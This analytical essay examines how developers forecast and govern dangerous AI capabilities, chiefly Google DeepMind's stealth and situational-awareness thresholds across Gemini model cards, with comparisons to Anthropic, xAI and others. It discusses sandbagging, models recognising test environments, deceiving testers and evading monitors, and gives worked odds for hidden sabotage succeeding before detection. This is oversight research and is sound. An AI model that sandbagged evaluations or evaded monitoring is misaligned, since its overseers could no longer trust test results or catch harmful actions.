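A forecast such as "Gemini will soon be good at stealth" is too vague to be proven wrong. Even a forecast that Gemini will reach the stealth and situational-awareness tracked capability level (TCL) by a certain date can be disputed. In an August 2026 model card, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its most capable models had reached no tracked or critical level. About seven weeks later, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the TCL. Someone who had predicted a crossing by October could claim to have been right, and a critic could object that approaching the level doesn't count as reaching it.

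A forecast avoids this if it names the suite, the pass bar, the elicitation and the date, and attaches a probability. For example:

"There is a 25% probability that, before 31 March 2027, at least one of our models will pass at least six of the eleven situational-awareness challenges in their November 2025 version. A model passes a challenge if it succeeds in at least 13 of 50 attempts, using the standard scaffold and no more than ten million tokens per attempt."

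Leaving out the elicitation could greatly change the forecast. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% with their own simple scaffold and 87% with the best public ones. The actual result was 80.9%, far above the first forecast but fairly close to the second, which was the only one about the best available agents.

The forecast statement should also cover what happens if the test is dropped or replaced. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework during 2025, so the survey's question about that risk could not be answered. Google's replacement of its instrumental reasoning levels in April 2026 would have made any forecast about them impossible to score for the same reason. A developer can keep a frozen copy of the suite for scoring old forecasts, and agree in advance to cancel a forecast if signs of sandbagging leave the result unknown.

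A forecast percentage is easy to misinterpret. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what share of panelists would eventually describe progress by 2030 as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the organisers first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. They changed the wording after criticism, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. A developer that wants to know the probability that a model will cross a threshold needs to ask forecasters for that probability directly.

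Once the date has passed, the Brier score for the 25% forecast is 0.56 if the crossing happened and 0.06 if it didn't. One result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, so it helps to make separate forecasts for each challenge and for several dates. Over many forecasts, events given a 25% chance should happen about a quarter of the time.

Even when missing a crossing would be very harmful, it is better for forecasters to report the probability they believe and put the caution into the rule for acting on it, such as raising an alert at 5%. Someone who believes the chance is 25% but reports 60% out of caution worsens their expected Brier score from 0.19 to 0.31, and later readers can't tell the caution from a real expectation.

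A developer can then use past forecasts to correct the growth rate assumed in the safety margin. If the median forecast is unbiased and the errors are independent, scores will exceed it in three consecutive rounds only one time in eight. A developer that sees this should suspect that its models are improving faster than the margin allows, and raise the assumed growth rate before the next round.

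## What follows when a score nears or crosses the threshold

When a model triggers an alert, the developer has to find out how dangerous the model is and decide what to change. Google has published a procedure for this, but only for its critical capability levels (CCLs). In April 2026 it moved stealth and situational awareness to a tracked capability level (TCL). Compared with its earlier commitments, Google now promises to do less before a model reaches the level and more afterwards.

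### From an alert to a response plan

After a model reaches the alert threshold for a CCL, Google takes these steps:

1. It assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, involving internal and external experts "as needed".
2. It draws up a response plan to prepare for future models that reach the CCL.
3. It carries out the plan. Most plans centre on mitigations, but if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include a new alert threshold.

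An alert alone doesn't restrict a model. If the assessment puts the model below the CCL, Google treats the risk as acceptable for further development and release. Google sets no deadline for the response plan and doesn't name the people who must approve it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, finds similar gaps across the industry. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The GovAI blog post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that commitments about when Google will seek outside input would increase confidence in the framework. The phrase "as needed" leaves that choice to Google, whose own model is under review.

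Google's possible mitigations for misalignment include limiting a model's affordances (its tools and permissions), monitoring it, auditing it and training it to be better aligned. Limiting affordances works best against harm that takes a single success, because a model that can't change production code can't plant a flaw in it. Monitoring works best when the model has to stay hidden. In an earlier example, a model succeeded undetected on 5% of attempts and was caught on 1%, so its chance of succeeding before being caught was 83%. If a new monitor cuts undetected successes to 2% and raises detections to 20%, that chance falls to 9%. A response plan could set such a figure as its goal and require testers to confirm that it has been met.

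Once a model reaches a CCL, Google supplements its risk assessment with a safety case, and its governance body must accept the remaining risk before an external release. For the CCLs on AI research, the same body must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. Google can continue developing the model in the meantime, as long as it considers the model's weights adequately secure.

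### What changed with the tracked level

Google follows a shorter procedure for the stealth and situational-awareness TCL.

| | CCL | Stealth and situational-awareness TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model reaches the level | Early-warning evaluations and an alert threshold | Early-warning evaluations |
| Response plan | Once a model reaches the alert threshold | None promised |
| After a model reaches the level | Risk assessment with a safety case | Periodic risk assessments |
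| Security of the weights | A recommended standard for each CCL | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| Informing governments | Google aims to do so if the risk to public safety is material and unmitigated | No stated aim |

Google's published results show the change. In February 2026, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below an alert threshold for misalignment. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) mentioned alert thresholds for every CCL, but for stealth and situational awareness it reported only that the model had not reached the TCL.

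In the invented suite of ten challenges, the target level was eight passes and the alert threshold was five. If the target is a CCL, five passes trigger a response plan. If it is a TCL, Google promises only to measure how close the model is to the target. Its firmer obligations begin at eight passes, and a monitor that takes two months to install might not be ready by then.

On paper, the consequence would be delay rather than danger, because Google requires approval before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached the TCL. That protection depends on Google testing the model before employees start using it, which the framework doesn't guarantee. Google may act earlier, since it says that, where appropriate, it applies mitigations before a model reaches a level. It could also keep an unpublished alert threshold for stealth, but nobody outside the company could hold it to that threshold.

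The move was also an improvement because Google had attached no risk acceptance criteria to the old misalignment levels, so an alert could go off without leading to a defined decision, even if the model later reached the level. The TCL has such criteria and periodic risk assessments, and Google lists monitoring of the model's written reasoning as one safeguard it might add. Google could have kept the early warning by giving the TCL an alert threshold, which would have taken little extra work because it already runs the tests.

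The case for the lighter procedure is that the response should be in proportion to the harm. Google DeepMind says it sharpened its CCL definitions to reserve the most rigorous governance for critical threats. However, the GovAI post points out that the TCL and CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework doesn't explain what the distinction means in practice. The same two words separate the stealth TCL from the CCLs for AI research. A model that is good at planting flaws in software but poor at research could cause severe harm while reaching only the TCL, so it would get the lighter procedure.

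### The Gemini record

Google doesn't run the stealth and situational-awareness suites on every model it releases, and for some it relies on another model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Gemini 3 Flash is less capable. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) use the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) uses those for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The dates below come from Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*.

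| Model | Date | Basis for the decision | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Own tests: 3 of 11 situational-awareness and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Below the misalignment CCLs |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Results for Gemini 3 Pro | Unlikely to reach any CCL |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Own tests: almost 100% on three situational-awareness challenges, inconsistent on others; stealth similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Below the alert threshold |
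| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach any CCL |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach any CCL |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Own tests: situational awareness stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro, stealth similar | TCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL |
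| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Own assessment | Google could not rule out that the unmitigated model was approaching the TCL |

The reasoning for Gemini 3 Flash is sound if the model is weaker than Gemini 3 Pro in every area. The reasoning for the next two Flash models is less convincing. Google DeepMind concluded that neither had meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the framework's risk areas compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it also reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%.

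If we treat these scores as success rates, the gains are 0.87 and 1.95 in log-odds. Both are larger than the 0.81 that the earlier examples allowed for better elicitation. Google DeepMind may still be right, because these benchmarks don't measure stealth, and a model can get better at coding without getting better at hiding. It ran extra cyber tests on both models because that was the area that worried it most. But the stealth and situational-awareness challenges are mostly automated agent tasks, so it could easily have run those too.

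The May and July decisions also don't explicitly cover stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind published both decisions after moving these abilities to the TCL, but stated only that the models were unlikely to reach any CCL. The conclusion probably still applies to the two abilities, since the definition barely changed and Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below the old level. But the first explicit decision about the TCL in this series of cards came with Gemini 3.7 Flash, four months after Google introduced the level.

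Where Google did test the models directly, situational awareness rose twice in a row while stealth stayed "similar" each time. Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide steady growth. Suppose four successive models succeed on 5, 8, 12 and 17 of 50 attempts at a stealth challenge. Chance could easily explain each step, but the rise from 10% for the first model to 34% for the last is about three standard errors, and the last model exceeds a 25% threshold. A developer should therefore compare each new model with an old one as well as with the latest.

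Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a test environment but could not get around the restrictions there. Because the model could recognize the test, it may have been sandbagging, which makes its failure harder to interpret. Google DeepMind doesn't say in the model card whether it checked for this, and refers readers to a separate framework report for more detail.

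The cards have become less informative about these abilities. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a count of passes and charts for each challenge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind named three successes without giving a total. Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the lack of detail. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card gives no scores for either ability, only comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the remark about test environments.

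The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, notes that Google DeepMind open-sourced its evaluations, so outsiders can at least run them. But without the alert threshold, outsiders who reproduce a score still can't check the decision that Google based on it. The published challenges may also end up in the training data of later models, which would inflate those models' scores.

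The Argon finding is the closest that Google has publicly come to the TCL in this series, but its meaning and practical effect are unclear. The TCL is already defined by what Google cannot rule out, so saying that Google cannot rule out a model approaching that level hedges the same judgement twice. A model that came worryingly close to a CCL would reach an alert threshold and get a response plan. For the TCL, Google has only to assess how close the model is, and that assessment produced the finding.

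### Alerts without a crossing

Google's cyber tests are an example of a working alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach it, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash have reached it since, but none reached the CCL. Each time, Google kept its mitigations in place, and it gave later models more cyber testing than they would otherwise have had. For example, it ran new cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, even though it reused other models' results for them in other areas.

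Google DeepMind has also considered cost in its extra testing, because Google assesses cyber risk partly by how much a model would reduce the cost of a serious attack. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think when the cost of that computation was included. Even when the model used a lot of computation, the results didn't suggest that Deep Think made it more capable. A count of solved challenges would not have shown either result.

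Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the CCL because it solved none of the 13 more realistic challenges. The strength of this evidence depends on how a model at the CCL would do. If such a model had a 30% chance of solving each challenge, independently of the others, it would solve none of them only about 1% of the time. If its chance were 10%, it would solve none about 25% of the time, and a score of zero would be only weak evidence that a model is below the CCL. A developer should estimate how likely a model at the CCL is to solve each challenge before running the follow-up tests.

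An alert that has been on for more than a year no longer warns of anything new. Gemini 3 Pro failed only one of the 12 hard challenges this alert is based on, so scores can barely rise further. Google could add a second alert based on the realistic challenges, perhaps one that goes off the first time a model completes any of them. A similar pair of alerts would suit situational awareness if new models start passing most of the existing suite.

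Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in 2025, and until further analysis cleared the model, Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. Google designates such cases "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds mitigations accordingly. It must show that a model is below the CCL before it can relax its precautions, so a lack of good evidence leads to more caution.

Three months after releasing that model, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold. The newer model did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols. The conclusion differed because Google had changed its method. Version 3.0 of its framework puts more weight on the additional harm a model could be expected to cause in the real world and less on its capability in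 isolation. Google kept the CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution, even though the alert no longer applied.

Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the new threshold in February 2026. In August, Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached it, because expert testers found a modest improvement over what people could get from the web. Some of the experts also got accurate, usable information throughout both scenarios they tested. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

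### Moving a threshold after a model reaches it

The CBRN case raises the objection that a threshold constrains nobody if a developer can revise it after a model reaches it. A company that wants to release a model can always find some way in which the old test was too strict, and it has much less reason to look for ways in which the test was too lenient.

There is a good case for some revisions, though. Alert thresholds start out as rough guesses, and Google DeepMind called its own for stealth and situational awareness "somewhat arbitrary". Models will first reach the thresholds that are too low, so when a developer reviews a threshold because a model has reached it, the threshold will often be too low and raising it will be the right correction. A run of upward revisions is therefore not proof of bad faith.

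A developer that reviews thresholds only after alerts will fix the ones that cause false alarms but overlook the ones set too high, because no model reaches those until it is already dangerous. It should also review the thresholds that no model has reached. Google could do this when it reviews its whole framework, which it does at least once a year.

The safety of a revision depends on which number changes. In the invented suite, the three-pass margin between the alert at five and the target at eight covered one pass for weak elicitation and two for progress. If the developer raises the alert to six after one model reaches five, and to seven after another reaches six, the margin shrinks to one pass, though each increase may have looked minor. A model that passes six challenges will then trigger no alert. It may be able to pass seven, and its successor may be able to pass nine before the next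 test.

The result is different if new evidence shows that the target was wrong. Suppose the developer finds that a model needs ten passes to get around its oversight, not eight. The developer can then raise the target to ten and the alert to seven, which keeps the margin at three. So a developer that wants to raise an alert should have to show either that the target was too low or that the margin was larger than necessary. It can't show either by pointing out that the current model seems harmless, because the alert is meant to warn about the next model.

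Evidence about the target is easier to get for some risks than for others. For biological risk, Google considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work more than the internet alone. Such a trial measures something close to the harm itself. For stealth, the nearest equivalent would be to have a model that passes many of the challenges attempt sabotage in a sealed copy of the developer's real systems, with the usual reviewers and monitors. If the model nearly always gets caught, the developer has a reason to raise the target. Without such a test, an argument that the stealth threshold is too strict rests mostly on opinion.

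The plan should fix the number of follow-up analyses, and how to combine them, before the first result comes in. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is at the target level. A developer that runs up to three independent analyses and stops as soon as one is reassuring will clear such a model 49% of the time. If it instead requires all three to be reassuring, it will do so less than 1% of the time.

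Scoring older models under the new rules is another useful check. If a model that reached the old alert threshold falls below the new one on the same evidence, the difference must come from the rules. A developer should publish that comparison along with the old threshold and the reason for the change. It should also keep its mitigations running until the new threshold has been through at least one more round of tests, as Google did for CBRN. A mistaken revision would then do much less harm.

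Outsiders cannot easily verify any of this when the threshold is secret. In AI research, for example, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on RE-Bench, which Google called "substantially below" the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, which Google called "beneath" the threshold. The missing "substantially" may mean that the newer model was close to the threshold, or it may mean nothing. If Google had raised the threshold between the two reports, readers could not have known.

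Moving stealth and situational awareness to the TCL was also a kind of revision. Google made the change two months after reporting that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold, so it was not removing an alert that a model had just triggered. However, situational awareness was already improving quickly, and Google dropped the published alert six months before it said that Argon might be approaching the level. Google may have had good reasons for reclassifying the risk, but the alert would have been most useful during those six months.

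### How other developers decide

Other developers combine capability, behaviour and judgement in different ways, and none of the approaches described here bases the decision about scheming on a single score alone.

In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic argued that the model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals. The evidence for the first claim came from a test of sandbagging on research, a test of strategies for subverting oversight, and SHADE-Arena. The report also covers monitoring and other safeguards, and examines specific routes to catastrophe, such as the model quietly underperforming on safety research across many tasks.

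With this approach, one mistake need not ruin the conclusion. If the evidence about capability and the evidence about goals each had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, both would mislead only 4% of the time. But a model that could deceive its testers might corrupt both kinds of evidence at once, and the chance of both misleading would then be closer to 20%. Anthropic therefore asks, for each of the two claims, whether deception could have distorted the evidence. Readers still have to weigh the claims against each other, so two careful readers of the same report could disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed.

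The Future of Life Institute rates Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and praises its tests of scheming capabilities for strong elicitation. A year earlier, Anthropic itself lacked high confidence in its elicitation. The institute also recommends that Anthropic reverse changes it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments.

xAI draws the line between capability and behaviour differently from Google. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of behaviour, and measures how the model acts. It assesses dual-use capabilities separately, for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Stealth isn't one of those three areas. This has the advantage of measuring what the model does without a tester telling it to be devious. But a model that behaved well and had become very good at evading oversight would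 not stand out, and its developer would get no warning before its behaviour changed. Google's capability tests have the opposite weakness.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), assesses a wider range of loss-of-control risks: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The latest version uses more complex cyber scenarios and adds an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. These changes keep the tests relevant, but they make it harder to tell whether a model has moved closer to a threshold since the last edition, unless the laboratory reruns older models on the new tests.

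OpenAI assigns named risk levels, such as medium and high, to whole categories of risk. Outsiders can easily follow these levels and see when a developer's judgement has changed. But they can't see from the level alone which test result or argument changed it, or how close the model is to the next level up.

A developer could combine parts of these approaches by using a count of passes on a stealth suite as the alert, measuring behaviour separately to judge how urgently to respond, and writing a full argument like Anthropic's when deciding whether to deploy a model that has set off the alert. The count would serve only to ensure that the argument gets written.

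### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading developers have been publishing and updating fuller frameworks as EU and US compliance deadlines approach.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the EU chapter into a working document. METR wrote it in the voice of a fictional developer, drawing mainly on the Code and partly on common elements of existing company policies. It covers identifying and analysing risks and deciding whether to accept them. Some sections contain example language, and others are placeholders for the developer to complete.

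METR warns that its example may not fully adhere to the Code and doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. A developer can borrow the example's structure but shouldn't treat a safety margin or forecasting rule in it as a legal requirement. To determine the legal requirements, the developer has to work from the official text of the Code.
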